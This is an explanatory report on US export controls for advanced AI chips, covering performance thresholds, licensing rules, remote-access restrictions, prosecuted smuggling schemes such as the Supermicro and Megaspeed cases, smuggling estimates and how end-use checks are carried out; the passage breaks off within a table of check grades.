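# Enforcing AI Chip Export Controls: End-Use Checks, Random Sampling and Know-Your-Customer Rules for Cloud Computing

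## What do the chip export controls restrict, and who enforces them?

US export controls on AI chips restrict who may receive the processors that train and run large AI systems. The current controls date from October 2022 and are aimed mainly at China. Anyone, from the chip's designer in California to a reseller in Singapore, needs a licence from the US government to send one of these chips to a restricted buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licences and investigates breaches.

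Such rules are harder to enforce than to write, because an AI chip fits in one hand, sells for tens of thousands of dollars and can pass through several owners. Its owner can also rent out its computing power over the internet without handing over the chip. Governments and researchers have proposed inspecting buyers' premises, randomly sampling registered chips, checking chips' locations remotely and requiring cloud companies to establish who their customers are. Governments have adopted some of these measures. What they can achieve depends first on which chips the law controls and what it counts as an export.

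### Why governments treat the chips as strategic

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models that is powerful enough to fall under the controls. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and running the finished model is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and these chips do huge numbers of them at once. The best-known example is the H100, designed by the American company Nvidia. Developers link thousands of such chips in a data centre to train one large model.

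The official case for the controls is military. In the rule that tightened them in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that advanced AI models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms, and can make military decisions faster and more accurate. It listed uncrewed combat systems, automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks among the uses it feared, and cited China's aim of surpassing the military capability of the United States and its allies. There is also a commercial motive. In the same rule, the Bureau cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, which treats keeping American leadership in science and technology as a matter of national security.

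Chips are also practical to control because few companies can design or make them, and each chip is a physical object that someone must ship, house and power. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that anyone with access can copy.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication plus one addition) the chip can perform each second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip usually runs faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes results at different lengths comparable, and the highest result counts.

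Nvidia rates the H100, in its fastest version, at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so MacTOPS is half of it, about 494.5, and TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. In 8-bit mode the chip is twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the answer is the same. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which rely on skipping zeros in the data. The TPP calculation leaves that trick out.)

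The threshold for the strictest category is 4,800, so the H100 exceeds it more than three times over. TPP alone would leave an obvious way round, which is to buy a larger number of smaller chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The thresholds since then are:

| Category in the control list | TPP | Performance density |
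|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (most powerful) | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a (most powerful) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (less powerful) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b (less powerful) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside both categories if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This exemption is meant for products such as gaming cards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has checked more than 900 AI chip products against the tests for total performance, density and intended market.

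TPP measures only arithmetic performance, a limitation that matters more than it used to. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. Yet *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, puts it 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. Inference speed depends heavily on how fast a chip can read the model out of memory, which is a strength of the H20. A chip can therefore stay under the legal threshold and still be very useful to developers the controls are meant to hold back.

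### Exports, re-exports and transfers

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods with both civilian and military uses, cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Sending a server full of H100s from California to Singapore is an export. Sending it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export. Giving it to another company within Malaysia, or putting it to a different use there, is an in-country transfer. Any of the three may need a licence, and whoever carries it out is responsible for getting one. Congress gave BIS power over all three in the 2018 Act.

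Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. US law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Advanced chipmaking relies on American design software and tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version for advanced chips applies to every destination, and that BIS kept this scope when it rewrote other parts of the rules in November 2026.

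Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its destination and on the buyer's parent company. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is outside the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. Applications to send the most powerful chips to these places generally face a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Shipments to many other countries, in groups D:1 and D:4, also need a licence because the chips might be sent on to China, but the presumption there is approval. In November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the same risk, with an exception for buyers that belong to American companies.

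The membership of these groups changes. D:5 follows the State Department's embargo list, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* removed Cambodia from D:5 after the State Department lifted its embargo on the country in November 2025. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates, a large buyer of AI chips, out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, which receives favourable treatment.

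A Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery outside China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule on 31 May 2026, apparently because some exporters had come to doubt that it still applied. Ownership therefore matters as much as location to enforcers. A data centre in Johor with a Malaysian name may be a lawful or a forbidden destination, depending on who owns the tenant.

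### What a seller must know

Shipping a controlled chip directly to China without a licence is a breach whatever the seller believed. Many other duties depend on a person's "knowledge" of the end use, end user or final destination of the goods, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its official guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*.

Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, as well as certainty. Officials may infer that awareness if a seller disregards obvious facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A seller must therefore look for warning signs, known as "red flags" in the guidance, and resolve them before going ahead. Common ones include a buyer with no evident use for the product, a refusal to discuss what it is for, an offer of cash for an expensive order, and a freight company named as the final recipient. The Bureau of Industry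 and Security (BIS) added five more for chips in 2023, and its separate advice lists signs specific to the diversion of advanced chips, along with checks that companies can make.

Under this standard, a distributor has probably broken no law if it sells chips to a plausible Malaysian company, sees no warning sign and never hears of the chips again, even if they reach Shenzhen within a month. The more carefully a smuggler prepares the paperwork, the less likely the distributor is to have the knowledge that the standard requires for a violation.

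### Who enforces the rules, and with what penalties

BIS is both regulator and investigator. Its licensing staff review applications with other departments, and its enforcement agents open cases, detain shipments and visit buyers abroad. Other parts of the government sometimes help write its rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule and directed its release.

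BIS can impose civil penalties itself. The 2018 Act caps the penalty for each violation at $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the maximum for a $50 million shipment is $100 million. BIS can also revoke licences, bar a company from taking part in any trade in goods subject to the EAR, and place a foreign company on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell to it.

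The Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. Prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully, and a conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. They often add charges of smuggling or conspiracy and seek forfeiture of the goods and the proceeds. These penalties are heavy for an American executive or a distributor with American suppliers, but much less so for a shell company in a third country whose owners never travel to the United States and can quickly register another company.

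### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 sales policy

The controls of 7 October 2022 covered chips bound for China and Macau. They restricted chips based on both processing speed and how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models. The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November that year, dropped the connection test and used TPP and density instead. It also covered more countries and introduced the headquarters test.

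In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was much more ambitious than the earlier controls. It imposed a licence requirement for the most powerful chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described as worldwide, set different terms for different tiers of countries, and added controls on the weights (the learned numbers) of certain advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's client advisory *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. But that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

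The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts remained valid, since the rule had also restated older guidance. The headquarters test remained in force throughout because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, it came from the 2023 rule.

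The US then loosened its policy on some direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, provides for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. The memory cap partly addresses the weakness the H20 exposed.

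The applicant must meet a list of conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments to China and Macau stay at or below half the volume sold for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory confirms the chips' specifications before they leave the country, if it wishes by testing a representative sample of each batch.
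- The recipient screens its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports and in-country transfers to or within D:5 countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. An exporter may therefore be more likely to get a license to ship an H200 to a company in Beijing than to that company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

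How much this concedes depends on how many chips are exported. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, published a month before the policy took effect, estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American lead in AI computing power, leaving the US with between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much as China. The range is wide because it is uncertain how many chips China would buy and how far developers will adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips handle much better. The actual policy is much tighter than unrestricted export, so these estimates are an upper limit on how far it could reduce the lead.

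### Chips that move and computing power for rent

The law already forbids most of the onward sales that worry BIS, but BIS struggles to detect them. When a company exports chips from the United States, it files details in a government system, and since 2023 the commercial invoice has had to include the chip's control classification. A server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia generates no American export filing. If the Malaysian buyer then resells it to a neighbour, the only records may be held by the two companies, which have no wish to share them. BIS has little chance of learning that the chip has moved unless an official visits, an informant comes forward or an investigator traces the payments.

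For years, the law did not restrict renting access to chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. BIS reasoned that nothing had crossed a border, because the customer received only the results of a computation and no hardware or code. This was reasonable enough when the typical customer rented modest amounts of general-purpose computing. Applied to AI, it meant that a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could lawfully use thousands of them in another country, provided that the exporter had obtained any licence needed to put them there.

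In its October 2023 rule, BIS already cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips and were running data centres outside China, and it invited comments on customer checks for cloud providers. Three years later, McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Chinese companies had still been able to access advanced chips remotely. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence for chips that will supply significant computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.

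## How do restricted chips and computing power reach barred users?

An AI chip changes hands several times before anyone runs a model on it. Nvidia sells its processors to server makers such as Supermicro and Gigabyte, which build them into computers and sell those to distributors, data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described this chain to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 and conceded that there were "sources of leakages" along it, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

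Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or use that its export did not allow, and it can start at any of these sales. The hardware may be shipped to China, or it may stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it over the network. Such remote use was usually lawful until November 2026, so it usually did not count as diversion. Prosecutors have produced much evidence about physical shipments, but the evidence about rented chips comes mostly from journalists.

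### Front companies and false paperwork

In the simplest scheme, the smuggler uses a company whose main purpose is to buy chips. Distributors will not knowingly ship an H100 to Shenzhen, so the smuggler picks a company with an unremarkable address, which declares itself or another firm to be the end user. The company then sends the chips on, often through another country, and no single shipping document connects the original seller with the Chinese recipient. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws on press interviews with Chinese chip sellers. Most of the sellers confirmed that they worked with several distributors, used shell companies overseas and disguised shipments in simple ways, such as labelling them as tea or toys.

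Prosecutors describe a Florida case with nearly all of these elements. Fortune (2025) reported that federal agents had arrested four men over an alleged network that moved Nvidia chips from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. The Justice Department says the group bought the chips through a Tampa company that had a real-estate name but never dealt in property. It says the group exported 400 A100s, the predecessor of the H100, and that agents stopped two later shipments of newer chips. A senior department official described falsified paperwork and fake contracts in a statement republished by a Maryland law-enforcement centre (MCAC, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). Prosecutors also allege that the Chinese military wanted the chips for designing and testing weapons. The 400 A100s are a small quantity, enough to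 fill 50 ordinary servers.

In a larger case in Texas, a smuggling ring exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business. Two businessmen were in custody when the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, as reported in Axios' *DOJ* (2025), and a Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty that October. The chips were H100s and H200s. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which meant exporters would soon be able to apply to ship that chip there.

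In a third case, the sellers alerted the authorities before anything shipped. Prosecutors accuse three people of trying to order 750 servers for about $170 million, with Thai companies named as the purchasers although the servers were meant for China. The Daily Signal, an American news site, reported that 600 of the servers contained restricted chips and that Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off federal law enforcement. The purchases had apparently fallen through by February 2024.

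The evidence came much later, in February 2026, when border officers stopped one of the three at Newark airport on his return from Rome and took his phone and laptop. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, according to prosecutors, the phone contained a WhatsApp group named "GPU Partnership", whose members discussed getting servers to China through Thailand. One supplier had received an "End User Certification" that named another company as the end user. Such a certificate is only a buyer's statement about itself, so it can't show where the servers will end up. It does give the seller some legal protection, and it gives investigators a false statement to charge if the buyer lied.

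### A working company as the go-between

An order for a thousand servers attracts much less suspicion, if any, when it comes from a company with a real business than when it comes from one with no history. The largest prosecution so far centers on a company with a real business.

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Supermicro, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Chen reported in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that the central allegation is that the three had sold about $2.5 billion of equipment since 2024 to a Southeast Asian middleman, which the court papers call "Company-1". Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports, citing the indictment, that more than $510 million in servers bought by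 Company-1 went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Those weeks led up to the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date, which may explain the pace.

Prosecutors say that executives at the middleman helped write false documents presenting it as the end user, and that a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. When the manufacturer's auditors examined the middleman's compliance with export law, the defendants allegedly showed them non-working "dummy" servers in place of those sent to China, according to the American broadcaster KEYT.

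Each defendant faces one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, one of conspiring to smuggle goods and one of conspiring to defraud the United States, according to the business publication CFO Dive. Agents arrested Liaw and the contractor the day the charges were unsealed. No court has ruled on the allegations. Supermicro itself is not a defendant, as it noted the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

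The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars in total. Authorities in Southeast Asia have also brought cases. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

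### Data centres that pass servers on: the Megaspeed case

A cloud company can be an even better cover than a trading company. It has an obvious reason to order thousands of chips, and it has real data centres to put them in. If it installs most of the servers and sends the rest to China, its purchases look the same as an honest competitor's.

US investigators suspect something like this of Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips). Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than 136,000 chips since 2023 for between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed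 on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

The Commerce and Justice departments published a short history of the investigation on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police interviewed Alice Huang and carried out an end-use check, an official inquiry into whether a buyer holds and uses goods as declared. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which remains open.

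Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings from Malaysian trade records, which list at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, as Megaspeed imports in November 2025, five months after the cut-off. Nvidia says that since the ban it has sent Megaspeed only parts and replacements, with Commerce's permission. Those are unlikely to account for 17,544 chips, so the chips probably came through another company that wasn't bound by Nvidia's refusal to sell.

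Nvidia also could not say reliably how many chips Megaspeed had. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. But when it told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through server makers, its count was 50,000 too low, more than a third of the reported total. Nvidia also told the US government it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In December 2025 it said it had checked further warehouses holding the missing equipment, but did not say how many chips it found there.

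None of this shows that chips went to China. A bad count may only mean bad records, and chips may be stored in a warehouse until a building is ready for them. The evidence of diversion is more recent and less well sourced. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reported that police acting on an FBI request had searched Megaspeed's Indonesian arm early in 2026. They found server racks, apparently still packed, but no chips. An unnamed Indonesian official said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are harder to dismiss than this single anonymous account.

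On 28 November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Within days, a spokesman for the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips was one the company had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). If he is right, Gigabyte delivered the server to a permitted country, and the breach came in a later sale or shipment that the company may not have known about.

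BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not find that diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed maintains that it did "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

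Megaspeed was listed about two years after the investigation opened. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that four departments had wanted to list Megaspeed for months but that "commerce has the pen". DayOne, a large data centre operator, quickly dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix because of the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

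### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Restricted chips reach barred users in two main ways: smuggling and remote access. Smugglers often buy chips through shell companies or resellers in countries where the sale is allowed, then ship them on to China. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Barred users can also rent computing power from cloud providers whose chips are in other countries. Because the chips never enter China, inspecting shipments doesn't detect this use, and a provider that doesn't verify its customers may not know who is using them.

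Speaking of smuggling in general, Huang told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). When Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded him that he had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion, he replied that this had not been a lie and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

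Huang (2026) wrote in his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This claim covers only what Nvidia believed at the time of sale. It does not address where the chips are now or whether Nvidia ignored warning signs, which can amount to knowledge under the EAR. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it.

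There are several accounts of why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told Senator Mike Rounds that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". According to the government's history, the decision came a month after investigators asked for Nvidia's records. In mid-2026, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity around Alice Huang. These accounts are more or less compatible, but if the boxes were the reason, it is odd that Nvidia was vouching for Megaspeed's inventory five months later and that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia partner in November 2026.

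Senator Ruben Gallego also told Huang that a holding company belonging to Alice Huang had once owned Megaspeed directly. According to the third-hour transcript from Decoding Fox News, Huang replied that he had never heard of the holding company and recalled a Singaporean firm with a Singaporean owner. His answer matters because a seller cannot apply the headquarters test if it knows only the name on the order.

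### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Johor or Jakarta avoids most of these problems. It doesn't need a smuggler or pay a black-market premium, and the data center operator can still get repairs and software updates from the manufacturer. The main drawback is that the operator can end the lease, and a government can order it to do so.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives and used the data to train models on about 300 rented servers, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta owned by the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Neither arrangement clearly broke the law at the time.

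The reported deals show that Chinese firms could rent chips by the thousand, but they can't be used to estimate the total number rented. A company that rented out chips abroad generally had no duty to tell BIS who its customers were, so BIS had no set of filings to count. Customers had little reason to publicize their leases, and a provider's total number of chips doesn't show how many it rents to Chinese companies.

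Owners of smuggled chips in China can also rent them out by the hour. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The lower prices make a severe shortage unlikely, but they are weak evidence of how many chips China had, because prices also depend on demand.

### How many chips reach China?

The most frequently quoted estimate, from CNAS, is that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

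The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, a method for combining uncertain quantities. It covers two routes that the researchers thought likely for large-scale smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in various countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large lots directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-export part of them. For each input, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, the researchers chose a range of plausible values, based on reported cases where they could. The computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the figure that half of the totals exceed.

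An example with invented numbers shows why the range of results is so wide. Suppose there are between 3 and 15 front companies, each buys between 5,000 and 20,000 chips a year, and each sends on between 20% and 80% of them. Each range looks reasonable, but the lowest possible total is 3 × 5,000 × 0.2 = 3,000 chips, and the highest is 15 × 20,000 × 0.8 = 240,000, which is 80 times as many. Most random draws would fall well inside those limits, but a better estimate of even one input, especially the share of chips sent on, would narrow the range more than any refinement of the method.

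Megaspeed has reportedly bought 136,000 chips since 2023, nearly as many as CNAS's median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2024. Any national total would therefore change noticeably depending on whether Megaspeed diverted none, a tenth or half of its chips. Investigators have been trying to find out how many it diverted since 2024.

The study also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s by December 2024. A Chinese start-up founder had separately guessed that the country held more than 100,000. The agreement with the simulation's median is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation draws on much of the same press reporting. The study acknowledges that advertised stock figures are also unreliable, since two sellers may list the same servers or a seller may advertise stock that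 it only hopes to obtain.

Court cases are firmer evidence, but they miss an unknown number of schemes because they cover only those that investigators found, presumably the more careless ones. They can also overstate how much arrived. The $170 million order in the Thai case never went through, and the $160 million in the Texas case includes attempts. The cases are also hard to add up, because some are reported in dollars and others in servers or chips, and chips differ in performance. By the legal measure, one H100 equals about three A100s.

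With those cautions, the Supermicro indictment gives a rough check on the bottom of the range. Megaspeed's reported purchases work out at about $35,000 a chip, server included, and one H100 order in the CNAS study works out at $50,000. At those prices, $510 million of servers would contain between 10,000 and 15,000 chips. If the prosecutors are right, a single scheme moved as many chips in about three weeks of 2025 as the lowest CNAS estimate for all of 2024. The bottom of the range therefore looks too low, at least for 2025. If everything the middleman bought went to China, the full $2.5 billion would represent about 50,000 to 71,000 chips at the same prices.

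The importance of smuggled chips to China depends on what other computing power it can get. CNAS estimated that they made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%, and between 1% and 30% of its capacity for running models, with a median of 6%. The totals included Huawei's chips and legally imported H20s. CNAS expected the smuggled share to rise after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. The January 2026 policy on the H200 probably weakens the motive to smuggle older chips but leaves a strong motive to smuggle Blackwells, the generation Bloomberg reported in Shanghai.

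Earlier figures were more speculative. In 2023, when few smuggling cases were known, Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, wrote scenarios of how smuggling might grow. These scenarios are now mainly of historical interest. Grunewald later worked on the CNAS simulation, which could draw on real orders and prices.

### Which tool could detect which route

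Each route leaves a different trace, so a check that works against one may be useless against another.

| Route | What gives it away | Tools that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Front company buying from a distributor | No real business, or a hidden owner | Know-your-customer checks by the seller, including on the beneficial owner |
| False end-user declaration | The declared user does not have the chips | End-use check at the declared address |
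| Shipment onward through a third country | The chips have a new holder or country | Chip registry with random sampling; remote location checks |
| Data centre that resells some of its servers | Some chips are missing from a genuine site | Inspection that matches individual chips to a registry; remote location checks |
| Rental to a barred user | The customer, or its parent company | Know-your-customer checks by the cloud provider |

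The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show a risk for the second and fourth rows: an inspector who counts boxes can count fakes. The inspector also needs a way to confirm that a particular chip is inside and working. When a barred user rents computing power, even a perfect hardware inspection finds nothing wrong, because every chip is in its rack, in the right country and with its declared owner. Only the provider's customer records could show that the user is in Shanghai.

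## What happens in an end-use check, and how well have checks worked?

BIS relies mainly on end-use checks to find out whether a foreign buyer is genuine and still has the goods. Officials make a pre-licence check while deciding on a licence application, to see whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, they make a post-shipment verification to see whether the goods are where they should be, and only this check can reveal that chips have gone missing.

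### From a shipping record to a visit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks meant to keep goods out of Russia and Belarus and described how they work. First, an analyst called an export compliance specialist searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations. BIS issues a targeting strategy each year to guide the search.

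Once a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The specialist also tries to get the paperwork from the exporter: the licence and its conditions, the invoice or purchase order, the transport documents, and a description or photograph of the goods. An export control officer then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government, and visits in person.

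BIS has few such officers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) counted eleven, in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. Singapore was the only post in Southeast Asia, where the middlemen in most of the known chip diversion cases are located. Each officer covers a surrounding region. Countries outside these regions could expect a visit only once every two or three years, from a "Sentinel team" of two agents who fly in from the United States.

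The officer has to find out whether the buyer is what it claims to be, whether it received the goods, and whether it still has them, has used them up or has sent them abroad. For AI servers, that would mean finding the machines in their racks, matching their serial numbers to the shipping documents, checking whether they are running, and asking for sales records if any are missing.

How thoroughly an officer can inspect a site depends on the time available. A Sentinel team usually makes 25 to 30 checks in a week, or five or six per working day, including travel. That leaves enough time to discover that a company's address is an empty office, or to open a few boxes, but not to count a hall of 10,000 chips, which would fill 1,250 ordinary servers.

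### Why the host government must agree

US export controls apply to a controlled chip anywhere in the world, but US officers have no police powers abroad. Under international law, one country's officials may not investigate on another's territory without its consent. BIS therefore needs the host government's agreement as well as the buyer's cooperation. Some governments also take part, as Singapore's police did when BIS agents interviewed Alice Huang of Megaspeed in June 2025.

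In China, US officers conduct checks under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. They send each request to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, which contacts the company, sets a date and normally sends its own staff along. The ministry can therefore block a check by never scheduling it.

In October 2022 BIS announced a penalty for this kind of delay. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, and after another 60 days would begin moving the company to the more restrictive Entity List. BIS approved 62 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022, which ended a week before the announcement, and 238 in fiscal year 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a second audit published in June. The threat of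 listing probably explains much of the increase, although China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter.

These visits can do little about AI chips smuggled into China, since nobody declares an address there for them. They matter more for chips sold there under licence, such as the H200s that US policy has allowed since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reported in July 2026 that Beijing was refusing to let Chinese companies buy H200s, so there may be few to inspect. Checks aimed at smuggling depend most on the consent of the governments of Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

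### Grades and the Unverified List

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three grades. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor decides the final grade.

| Grade | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow | Nothing further |
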